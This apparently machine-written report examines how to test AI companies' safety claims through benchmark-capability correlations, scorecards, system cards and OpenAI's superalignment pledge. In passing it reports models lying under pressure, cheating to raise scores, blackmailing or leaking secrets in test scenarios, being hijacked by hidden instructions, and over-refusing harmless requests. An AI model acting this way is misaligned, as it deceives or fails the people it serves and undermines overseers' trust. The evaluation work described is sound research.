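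In the other experiment, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a website for freelancers. Some of the 79 applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. They asked for an average of $73.10, 44% less than the other applicants' average of $130.59.

That figure probably exaggerates the effect, because a few very high bids in the control group widened the gap. When Burbano removed the top and bottom 2% of bids and allowed for differences in experience and gender, the gap shrank to about $33. By chance, the group that read the message also included more people living in Asia and fewer in the United States, but an analysis that allowed for this still found a gap of about $49. The message also promised excellent service to customers, and Burbano couldn't separate the effect of that promise from the effect of the rest of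 the message.

Still, these experiments are good evidence that unverified claims can change what people do when money is at stake. The Mechanical Turk company was fictitious, so nobody could have checked its charitable record. The start-up had described only its goals, which any company could easily have announced.

Workers may have responded for selfish reasons. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, 46% of those who read a message agreed that it was a sign of a trustworthy employer, and they were willing to work for about 3 cents less than those who didn't agree. Burbano suggests that workers expected a generous company to treat them fairly too, but cautions that these survey answers show only a correlation. A developer's talk of safety could likewise attract an engineer with no interest in AI risk, by making the developer sound like a decent employer. Altruism may also matter. Burbano (2019),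 in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that a message about charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, and that the workers who cared most about helping others responded most.

These jobs differ greatly from a research post at a frontier developer. Someone applying for a one-minute task has no reason to investigate the employer, whereas an AI researcher can spend weeks talking to current and former staff, and will see much more after joining. A false safety claim may therefore win the developer only a few months of work before the researcher resigns. But candidates who care about safety may also give up much more to work for a safe developer than an online worker gives up for a charity, because the developer's approach to safety affects what they will do all day, so a claim they believe is more valuable to the developer.

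Counts of people moving between companies can't show by themselves whether safety claims attract job seekers. Suppose five engineers leave Dunmore for Larkfield for every one who moves the other way. They may think Larkfield is safer, or Larkfield may pay more, have better computers or be about to list its shares. An investor in Larkfield who published the count would also have a reason to choose the period and job titles that made Larkfield look most attractive. The count would be more informative if it changed just after Larkfield kept or broke a safety promise, while pay at both companies stayed the same.

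A survey could ask researchers whether their employer's safety work matches its public claims. It would have to be anonymous, and even then employees with valuable shares might be reluctant to criticise the company. An experiment could measure the effect on recruitment more directly. Larkfield could randomly vary the messages it sends to engineers it wants to hire, with some describing only the job, some adding that Larkfield takes safety seriously, and some linking to an outside evaluator's report. It would compare how many people replied, what salary they wanted and how many accepted an offer. Six months later, researchers could ask the new employees whether the job matched the message. If the vague safety message attracted equally good people at the same salary as the message linking to the report, Larkfield would have no recruitment reason to pay for an evaluator.

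## Statistical tests of whether safety benchmarks measure safety

When a developer backs up a safety claim with a number, it is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score seems more solid than "our safest yet", and outsiders can often rerun the test. But the score supports the claim only if the benchmark measures safety. Social scientists call this requirement, that a test measure what it is meant to measure, construct validity. A test of honesty, for example, may mostly measure how much a model knows.

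In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure safety by comparing models' safety scores with their general ability, since simply training a larger model can raise both.

### From many scores to one correlation

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 open chat models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that no single test would dominate.

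They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's 12 scores to one. With only two tests, each model would be a dot on a graph of one score against the other. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud. The method finds the line along which the cloud is longest, and a model's position on that line is its capability score. A model that is one standard deviation above average on one test and two above on the other gets (1 + 2)/√2, or about 2.1. With 12 tests, those that agree most with the rest get more weight. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test scores. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

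Finally, they correlated the capability score with each safety benchmark, after reversing some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models. Take five models:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on safety | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Difference, squared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

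The formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of models. Here that gives 1 − 6×2/(5×24) = 0.9. The result can range from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. A result of 0.9 suggests that the safety benchmark mostly tracks capability, although five models are too few to be sure. Of the 120 possible safety rankings, 5 would give 0.9 or more, so a random ranking would do so about 4% of the time.

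Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model, and mostly got similar results.

### What they found

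About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The main results for chat models were as follows:

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Whether people prefer the model's answers | 0.79 (MT-Bench), 0.62 (Chatbot Arena) |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 (ETHICS) |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 (MACHIAVELLI) |
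| Resisting the urge to tell users what they want to hear | −0.67 (Sycophancy) |
| Bias | −0.37 (BBQ, ambiguous questions), 0.29 (CrowS-Pairs), 0.33 (Discrim-Eval) |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 (TruthfulQA) |
| Supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to check | 0.78 (GPQA), 0.89 (QuALITY) |
| Coping with deliberately tricky text | 0.82 (ANLI), 0.66 (AdvGLUE), 0.46 (AdvGLUE++) |
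| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 (three kinds of attack) |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 (three parts of WMDP) |

Benchmarks with similar aims could give very different results. More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but behaved no better in adventure games. They were also better at handling text designed to trick them, but no better at resisting jailbreaks.

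Even two versions of the same benchmark can differ in how closely their scores track capability. BBQ asks questions that tempt a model to rely on a stereotype. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. In the disambiguated version, the passage contains the answer, and scores on this version had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. The BBQ paper included the disambiguated version only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind and other developers reported it as a safety measure.

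The scoring rule can also make a more accurate model appear better calibrated than it is. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose Dunmore's model is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence. Its calibration error is zero and the second term is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. Larkfield's model is right 95% of the time but always assigns 85% confidence. Its squared calibration error is 0.01 and the second term is 0.95 × 0.05, for a total of about 0.06. Lower scores are better, so Larkfield's model gets the better score even though it is less well calibrated.

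In Ren and colleagues' tests of language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, whereas a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. They accept that the Brier score can be useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways safety-washing happens. Through "safety by association", people treat anything by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research. For public relations, companies under pressure from the public or regulators report safety scores that correlate with capability to look responsible. To win grants, researchers describe capability work as safety work because funders want safety work.

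These explanations are plausible, but the correlations don't test them. A high correlation shows that a company could pass off a larger model as progress on safety, but it doesn't show that any company did so deliberately. Ren and colleagues also reported one of the study's highest correlations for ETHICS, a benchmark whose creation was led by one of them, Dan Hendrycks.

### What a correlation leaves out

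A benchmark can be highly correlated with capability and still measure something that matters. Suppose Larkfield's new model gives dangerous medical advice half as often as the old one, only because it is larger and knows more medicine. Patients are safer, and Larkfield can truthfully say so. But it would mislead people if it credited its safety team or implied that the model was also harder to misuse.

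Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with where researchers should spend their effort. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post accompanying the paper, they argued that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. That is reasonable advice for a small research budget, but a problem that will disappear in two years can still hurt people who use today's model.

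A correlation across models also can't show what a particular safety intervention achieved. If new training raised the safety scores of all five models in the earlier example by 20 points, their order wouldn't change and the correlation would still be 0.9. To measure the effect of the training, Larkfield would have to compare the same model with and without it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, argues that a benchmark can usefully detect the effect of a change even if it is a poor general measure. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), training aimed specifically at safety made AI agents much less vulnerable than gains in general capability would predict.

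A reader of the post pointed out that the correlations might arise partly because newer models tend to be more capable and their developers may also have put more safety work into them. Both scores could then rise without one causing the other. The reader added that choosing models with unusually strong safety training could make a benchmark look less correlated with capability. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations were not evidence of cause and depended on which models and capability tests the researchers chose, but defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems would persist.

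Another reader asked about the size of the improvement. If every model scores between 70 and 71 on a benchmark, the scores could be perfectly correlated with capability, but nobody could advertise a larger model as a breakthrough. An author largely accepted this point too.

Some of the correlations are also imprecise. If the models were independent, a correlation of 0.33 from 26 models would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6. Models from the same family are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The gap between 0.33 and 0.82 is large enough to take seriously, but a benchmark just below the 0.4 threshold may not differ much from one just above it.

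A negative correlation between capability and safety scores may be a warning that more capable models are more dangerous. WMDP asks about dangerous subjects in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model gets a better safety score by answering fewer questions correctly. More capable models know more, so they pose more risk. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence of a similar pattern in behaviour, with some more capable agents being easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

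Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like WMDP are not prone to safety-washing, because making a model more capable doesn't improve its score. But a developer could still present a weak model's lack of knowledge as a safety achievement. If Dunmore sold a small model with little knowledge of chemistry, it could truthfully report an excellent WMDP score without doing any safety work. Customers would learn something about that model, but not how Dunmore would protect them from a more capable one.

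AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks, has a similar weakness. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that it counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models the paper compared on three safety benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score. It was also one of the weakest at graduate-level science, and when asked to sort records of agents' behaviour into safe and unsafe, it called 96% of the harmless ones unsafe. It may have refused many of the harmful tasks, but it may also have been not capable enough to finish them.

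### Separating honesty from knowledge

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to design one with a low correlation. They also want developers to stop claiming improved safety unless a model's safety has improved relative to its capability. This rule is too strict if it prevents Larkfield from reporting its safer medical advice. Larkfield could instead say which harm became rarer and whether any specific safety work was responsible.

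*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) follows the advice about design by separating honesty (saying what you believe) from accuracy (believing what is true). Testers first ask a model a question without pressure to learn what it believes. Then they give it a reason to lie, such as instructions that reward a false answer, and compare its new statement with that belief. A model that says under pressure that Sydney is the capital of Australia is lying if it knows the capital is Canberra, but honest and inaccurate if it believes its answer.

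On this benchmark, models trained with more computation were more accurate but not more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found much the same among open models. It also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, scored 86% on accuracy but only 69% on honesty. Its honesty score was higher, at 74%, without extended reasoning.

MASK doesn't count evasion as lying, so a model that evaded every difficult question would get a perfect honesty score. MASK records evasions separately, and a reader who sees both figures can spot the problem, but a developer could advertise only the honesty score.

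### Tests on newer models

The 2024 correlations were measured on models that are now old, and Ren and colleagues expected the correlations to change. They noted that TruthfulQA scores had been less correlated with capability among weaker models, and thought resistance to sycophancy might also start to improve as models became more capable.

The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, then dropped 8 benchmarks that had technical problems or barely distinguished between models. About half the models came out in October 2024 or later, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash.

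Their results support Ren and colleagues, but less strongly than the 2024 figures might suggest. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to benchmarks for other safety concepts. But the average difference in correlation, ignoring sign, was only 0.04 overall and 0.06 among the newer models. The privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks had strong negative correlations with capability.

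Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models in different orders, while capability benchmarks with the same label, such as reasoning, usually ranked them similarly. This difference in agreement was larger among the newer models. If Larkfield's model came second on one bias benchmark and thirtieth on another, the company could truthfully advertise the better result. The disagreement doesn't prove that either benchmark is bad, because "bias" may cover several different things.

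Two benchmarks that both used an AI model to judge the answers tended to rank models similarly, even if they were supposed to measure different things. Shared marking methods predicted similar rankings better than shared subjects did.

For BBQ, Desai and colleagues used the accuracy score, which developers report most often. Models' rankings on it were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it is bad at reasoning.

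Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on WMDP illustrate the objection that safety training can change a correlation. The model refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues marked the refusals as wrong, so its score probably understated its knowledge of weapons. If other developers train their most capable models to refuse such questions, the strong negative correlation from 2024 could weaken or disappear, even though the models still have the knowledge.

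Wang and colleagues' study is smaller, and they ran each model only once per benchmark, but it shows how misleading correlations from a few models can be. They measured capability with GPQA, which Ren and colleagues had argued was a capability benchmark. Among seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed to do worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

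They also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models seemed to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models, but this shrank to −0.16 when they enlarged the group to 40. The uncertainty is too great to tell whether the relationship really changed. Models with similar capability scores but different developers often differed in safety. This fits the idea that developers' choices matter, but doesn't show which choices.

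One popular score didn't require a model to tell safe from unsafe. In R-Judge, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records it catches. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 52.7% on the first and 100% on the second, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. That is higher than the F1 of 5 of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

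*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% tested only a single exchange with a model. These benchmarks may miss a model that refuses a direct request but complies after a long attempt to persuade it.

### What developers still report

Desai and colleagues checked 11 major releases between April 2025 and March 2026 for citations of the benchmarks in their study. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark cited for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. So two leading developers' main evidence about bias was still a score that may largely reflect reasoning. None of the 11 releases is listed as citing ETHICS or TruthfulQA. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported sycophancy and WMDP, on which more capable models had done worse in 2024. Those are better choices because xAI couldn't count on a more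 capable model to improve the scores.

Some of Anthropic's more recent reports separate qualities that a single score would combine. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported honesty under pressure separately from factual accuracy for Claude Mythos 5.1. It said the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, which a test of knowledge alone could have missed.

In July, Anthropic reported how often Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The second figure matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. In Desai and colleagues' study, models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42 between the two kinds of benchmark.

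Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but less aligned overall than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. This fits Ren and colleagues' prediction about sycophancy, and suggests that alignment and capability may now rise together among one company's models. But Anthropic may have trained the newer models harder against sycophancy, or put more safety work into the larger ones. Anthropic would have to publish results for the same model with and without its safety work to show how much that work contributed.

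## Scorecards of companies' promises and published practice

Several groups of researchers have graded AI companies rather than their models. They score each company by comparing what it has published with a list of criteria.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year later. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. Two of them separately answered every question for every company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks and news reports.

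The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas. The experts had evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, including news reports and companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

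*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the newest edition and scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Only some of the indicators concern safety, and a company can also earn points for disclosing its water use or training costs.

The three audits cover different companies and use different scales:

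| | White House commitments met | AI Safety Index | Transparency index, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | middle group |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | middle group |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) | middle group |
| Microsoft | 73% | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | middle group |
| Amazon | 67% | – | middle group |
| IBM | 53% | – | 95 |
| Apple | 13% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | D− (0.88) | – |
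| Alibaba | – | D− (0.87) | 26 (middle group) |
| xAI | – | F (0.65) | 14 |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.47) | 32 (middle group) |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | bottom group |

White House signatories met 53% of the criteria on average, and the eight not shown here met between 37% and 50%. Transparency scores averaged 41 overall, 36 in the middle group and 15 in the bottom group.

### Which promises companies keep

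Companies did much better on some White House commitments than on others:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publishing reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
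| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top figure is inflated because companies whose models don't produce audio or images passed automatically. The eight companies whose models do averaged 84%, which was still the highest. The paper gives the bottom figure as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir receives three points in the tables that it doesn't receive in the text. Some signatories also barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

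Every company reported what its model could do, which also helps advertise the model. Only Google and Inflection published evidence that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers, failed that question. A company would fail it if its safety team existed only for show, but also if the team had real power that the company never described publicly.

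Other promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each framework had to define when the company would consider a risk intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that threshold.

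METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks which companies have published a safety framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies have joined the original sixteen signatories, and that twelve companies have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026, well over a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still asking Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework.

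METR warns that it doesn't necessarily endorse the frameworks it lists. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision. Its reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

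Companies have been better at publishing documents and joining groups than at keeping promises that would restrict them. All sixteen White House signatories got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the same government-backed consortium. But the pattern partly reflects what auditors can see. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but a company that guards its model weights well may not disclose how.

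### Whether scores are rising

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Changes in method affected both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter, added new ones and scored four companies for the first time. Those four scored between 14 and 32, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49.

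Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to compile them in 2025. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how willing a company is to complete a long form.

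Some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Under the same new rules, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter indicators might lower some companies' scores more than others', but they are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

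Grades in the AI Safety Index have changed less. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic led with a C and the other five companies received a D+ or worse, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By the winter of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+. In the summer of 2026, Future of Life Institute reviewers raised Meta's grade, lowered four companies' grades and left three unchanged. OpenAI fell to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just 0.02 short of a C+. xAI declined more clearly, from a D to an F and from fourth place to seventh.

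### Whether system cards support their conclusions

A long system card can still leave out what a reader needs to judge it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers what a test measures, how testers scored it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how human experts performed, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion. It assesses the quality of the reporting, so a full report of a badly designed test could still meet it.

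*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's report came out after the model. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and all three authors then settled disagreements. They chose companies that were already among the most open.

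The best-reported test in each document at least partly met the following number of criteria:

| | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

These omissions could change a reader's view of the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and showed that it had improved somewhat. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison with experts is imperfect because the humans took a harder version of one test. Even so, most people would draw very different conclusions about safety from the two comparisons.

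In OpenAI's document, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's document came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. Still, a reader of the document had no reason to suspect that the easier version might hide an improvement.

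Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for the kind of planning an attacker would need.

All three documents missed the same seven criteria. One of these was to state what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion, which is necessary for demonstrating safety. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine the results to conclude that the risk was higher.

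These documents are now old, and Reed and colleagues' impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. The researchers also looked at only one kind of danger and one kind of test.

### Disclosure and practice

An auditor who combines disclosure and practice in one score has to decide how much each counts. Suppose Company A scores 9 out of 10 on disclosure and 4 on practice, while Company B scores 4 and 8:

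| | Disclosure | Practice | Score if disclosure counts for 70% | Score if disclosure counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Company B | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Company A scores higher under the first weighting and Company B under the second, although neither company has changed anything. They tie when disclosure counts for four ninths (about 44%) of the score.

Better weights can't solve the problem if the auditor learns about practice only from what companies disclose. B has published little, so the auditor might score its practice 3 instead of 8. A would then win under both weightings, 7.5 to 3.7 and 5.5 to 3.3. Wang, Huang and colleagues' study has this weakness, because a zero means only that they didn't find enough public evidence. They acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof, and that only the commitment on public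 reporting required publication.

The researchers' scoring rules could also be generous, since a company got credit for a constructive step even if it did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, even though, as the researchers note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

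IBM's results differ widely across the measures. Its transparency score of 95 is the highest of any company in three editions, but it met only about half of the White House criteria and hasn't published a framework for severe risks. It may need such a framework less urgently if its models are much less capable than those of the frontier developers. But a customer who saw only the transparency score might assume that IBM had one.

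The AI Safety Index depends less on what companies disclose, because its reviewers also consider news reports, benchmark results and lobbying. They concluded that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sent reassuring messages that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Even so, each of the top three companies scored best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, meaning preparation for catastrophic loss of control.

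Weighting the six areas differently would hardly affect Anthropic's first place, since it led in five and tied with its closest rivals at C+ in the sixth. The weights would matter more for lower-ranked companies. Meta, for example, ranked above Z.ai and Alibaba overall but below both on current harms.

Ranking first also doesn't mean that a company is safe. The same reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", and *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes the reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Krishan writes that Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Anthropic got a B− for current harms. The scores don't certify how safely individual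 models perform, according to *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026).

### Objections and interests

Some companies claim to have kept promises that the auditors marked as unproven. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues counted that material as public reporting, but required information sharing to go beyond what a company publishes. Meta's reading has some basis, since governments and rivals can read its publications, but it would let one act fulfil two promises. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but got no credit for them because it hadn't specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

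The need for secrecy is a better defence, especially for security, because a company that describes exactly how it protects its model weights may help a thief. Wang, Huang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company had met each of the security criteria, so the others could probably disclose more.

Similar concerns may explain some gaps in system cards. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out sample questions because they could help an attacker or because a future model might learn the answers in training. They recommend publishing a single question with the dangerous details removed. If its testing methods are sensitive or commercially valuable, a company could show everything to an independent party, which would publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. Before finalising their assessments, Reed and colleagues sent them to the three companies'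 safety teams and considered any objections.

The auditors have their own interests. The Future of Life Institute takes donations and campaigns about AI, so bad grades help its cause. Its reviewers are volunteers, but they include Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode campaigns for regulation, and David Krueger, who called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check whether campaigners marked more harshly than the other reviewers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the first edition's purpose was "not to shame anybody", but the institute now says openly that it wants to put reputational pressure on companies.

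The transparency index, the White House study and STREAM share contributors, so when they agree that companies disclose too little, their findings are not entirely independent. University researchers lead the first two. Rishi Bommasani, whom a Stanford fellowship funds, worked on all three. He also helped draft the EU's code of practice for AI, a role he says was unrelated to the White House study. Kevin Klyman worked on the index and the White House study, and took a job at Google in October 2025. The index's team says it had finalised its scores before then, and Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. STREAM's other contributors include staff of METR and of SecureBio, which makes tests that developers use.

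Testing models directly avoids relying on what companies disclose. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has launched a tracker that tests them on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. On tests of whether a model cheats to get a good score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading, a difference that a single grade for Google would hide. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst on the hijacking test.

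## Case histories of commitments that became costly

A case history follows a single promise until keeping it would mean losing money, time or a lead over a rival, whereas a scorecard records what a company has published at one moment. The important facts in each case are what the company promised, what it stood to lose by keeping the promise, what it did, and how it explained itself.

These case histories are not a random sample, however. Suppose a company called Larkfield makes ten safety promises that become expensive to keep, and it keeps six and breaks four. If reporters cover all four broken promises but only one of the six it kept, readers will think Larkfield breaks 80% of its expensive promises, when the true figure is 40%. A case history is good evidence of how a company behaved on a particular occasion, but it doesn't reliably show how often the company behaves that way. OpenAI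 appears in more of the well-documented cases than its rivals, perhaps partly because so many of its former employees have spoken publicly.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. OpenAI also invited researchers to apply for jobs in the same announcement.

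Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes the pledge as 20% of the company's total computing power, which could be a much bigger promise than the one OpenAI made. Suppose Larkfield has secured 100 units of computing power when it makes a pledge worded like OpenAI's, and 1,000 units four years later. It owes the team 20 units, only 2% of the later total, but a recruit who remembered the pledge as "20% of our computing power" might expect 200.

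Even the smaller amount of compute left fewer chips for training and running products. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team the same week, ten months after announcing it.

OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. The researchers could still do useful work that way, but the team that had been promised a fifth of the company's computing power no longer existed. In July, Democratic senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to meet its public safety commitments, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry to role focused on AI reasoning*. Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety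 efforts across the company. The 20% was no longer reserved for one team, and OpenAI could decide which projects counted as safety, a problem that also affects Anthropic's 6% figure.

Outsiders can't tell how far the team fell short of its share of computing power without figures for what it received. Leike was in a good position to know, though he was leaving after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. OpenAI broke the promise, at least as it was first worded, by closing the team. A shortage in the first year did not by itself break it, because the four-year term meant OpenAI could have provided most of the computing power later.

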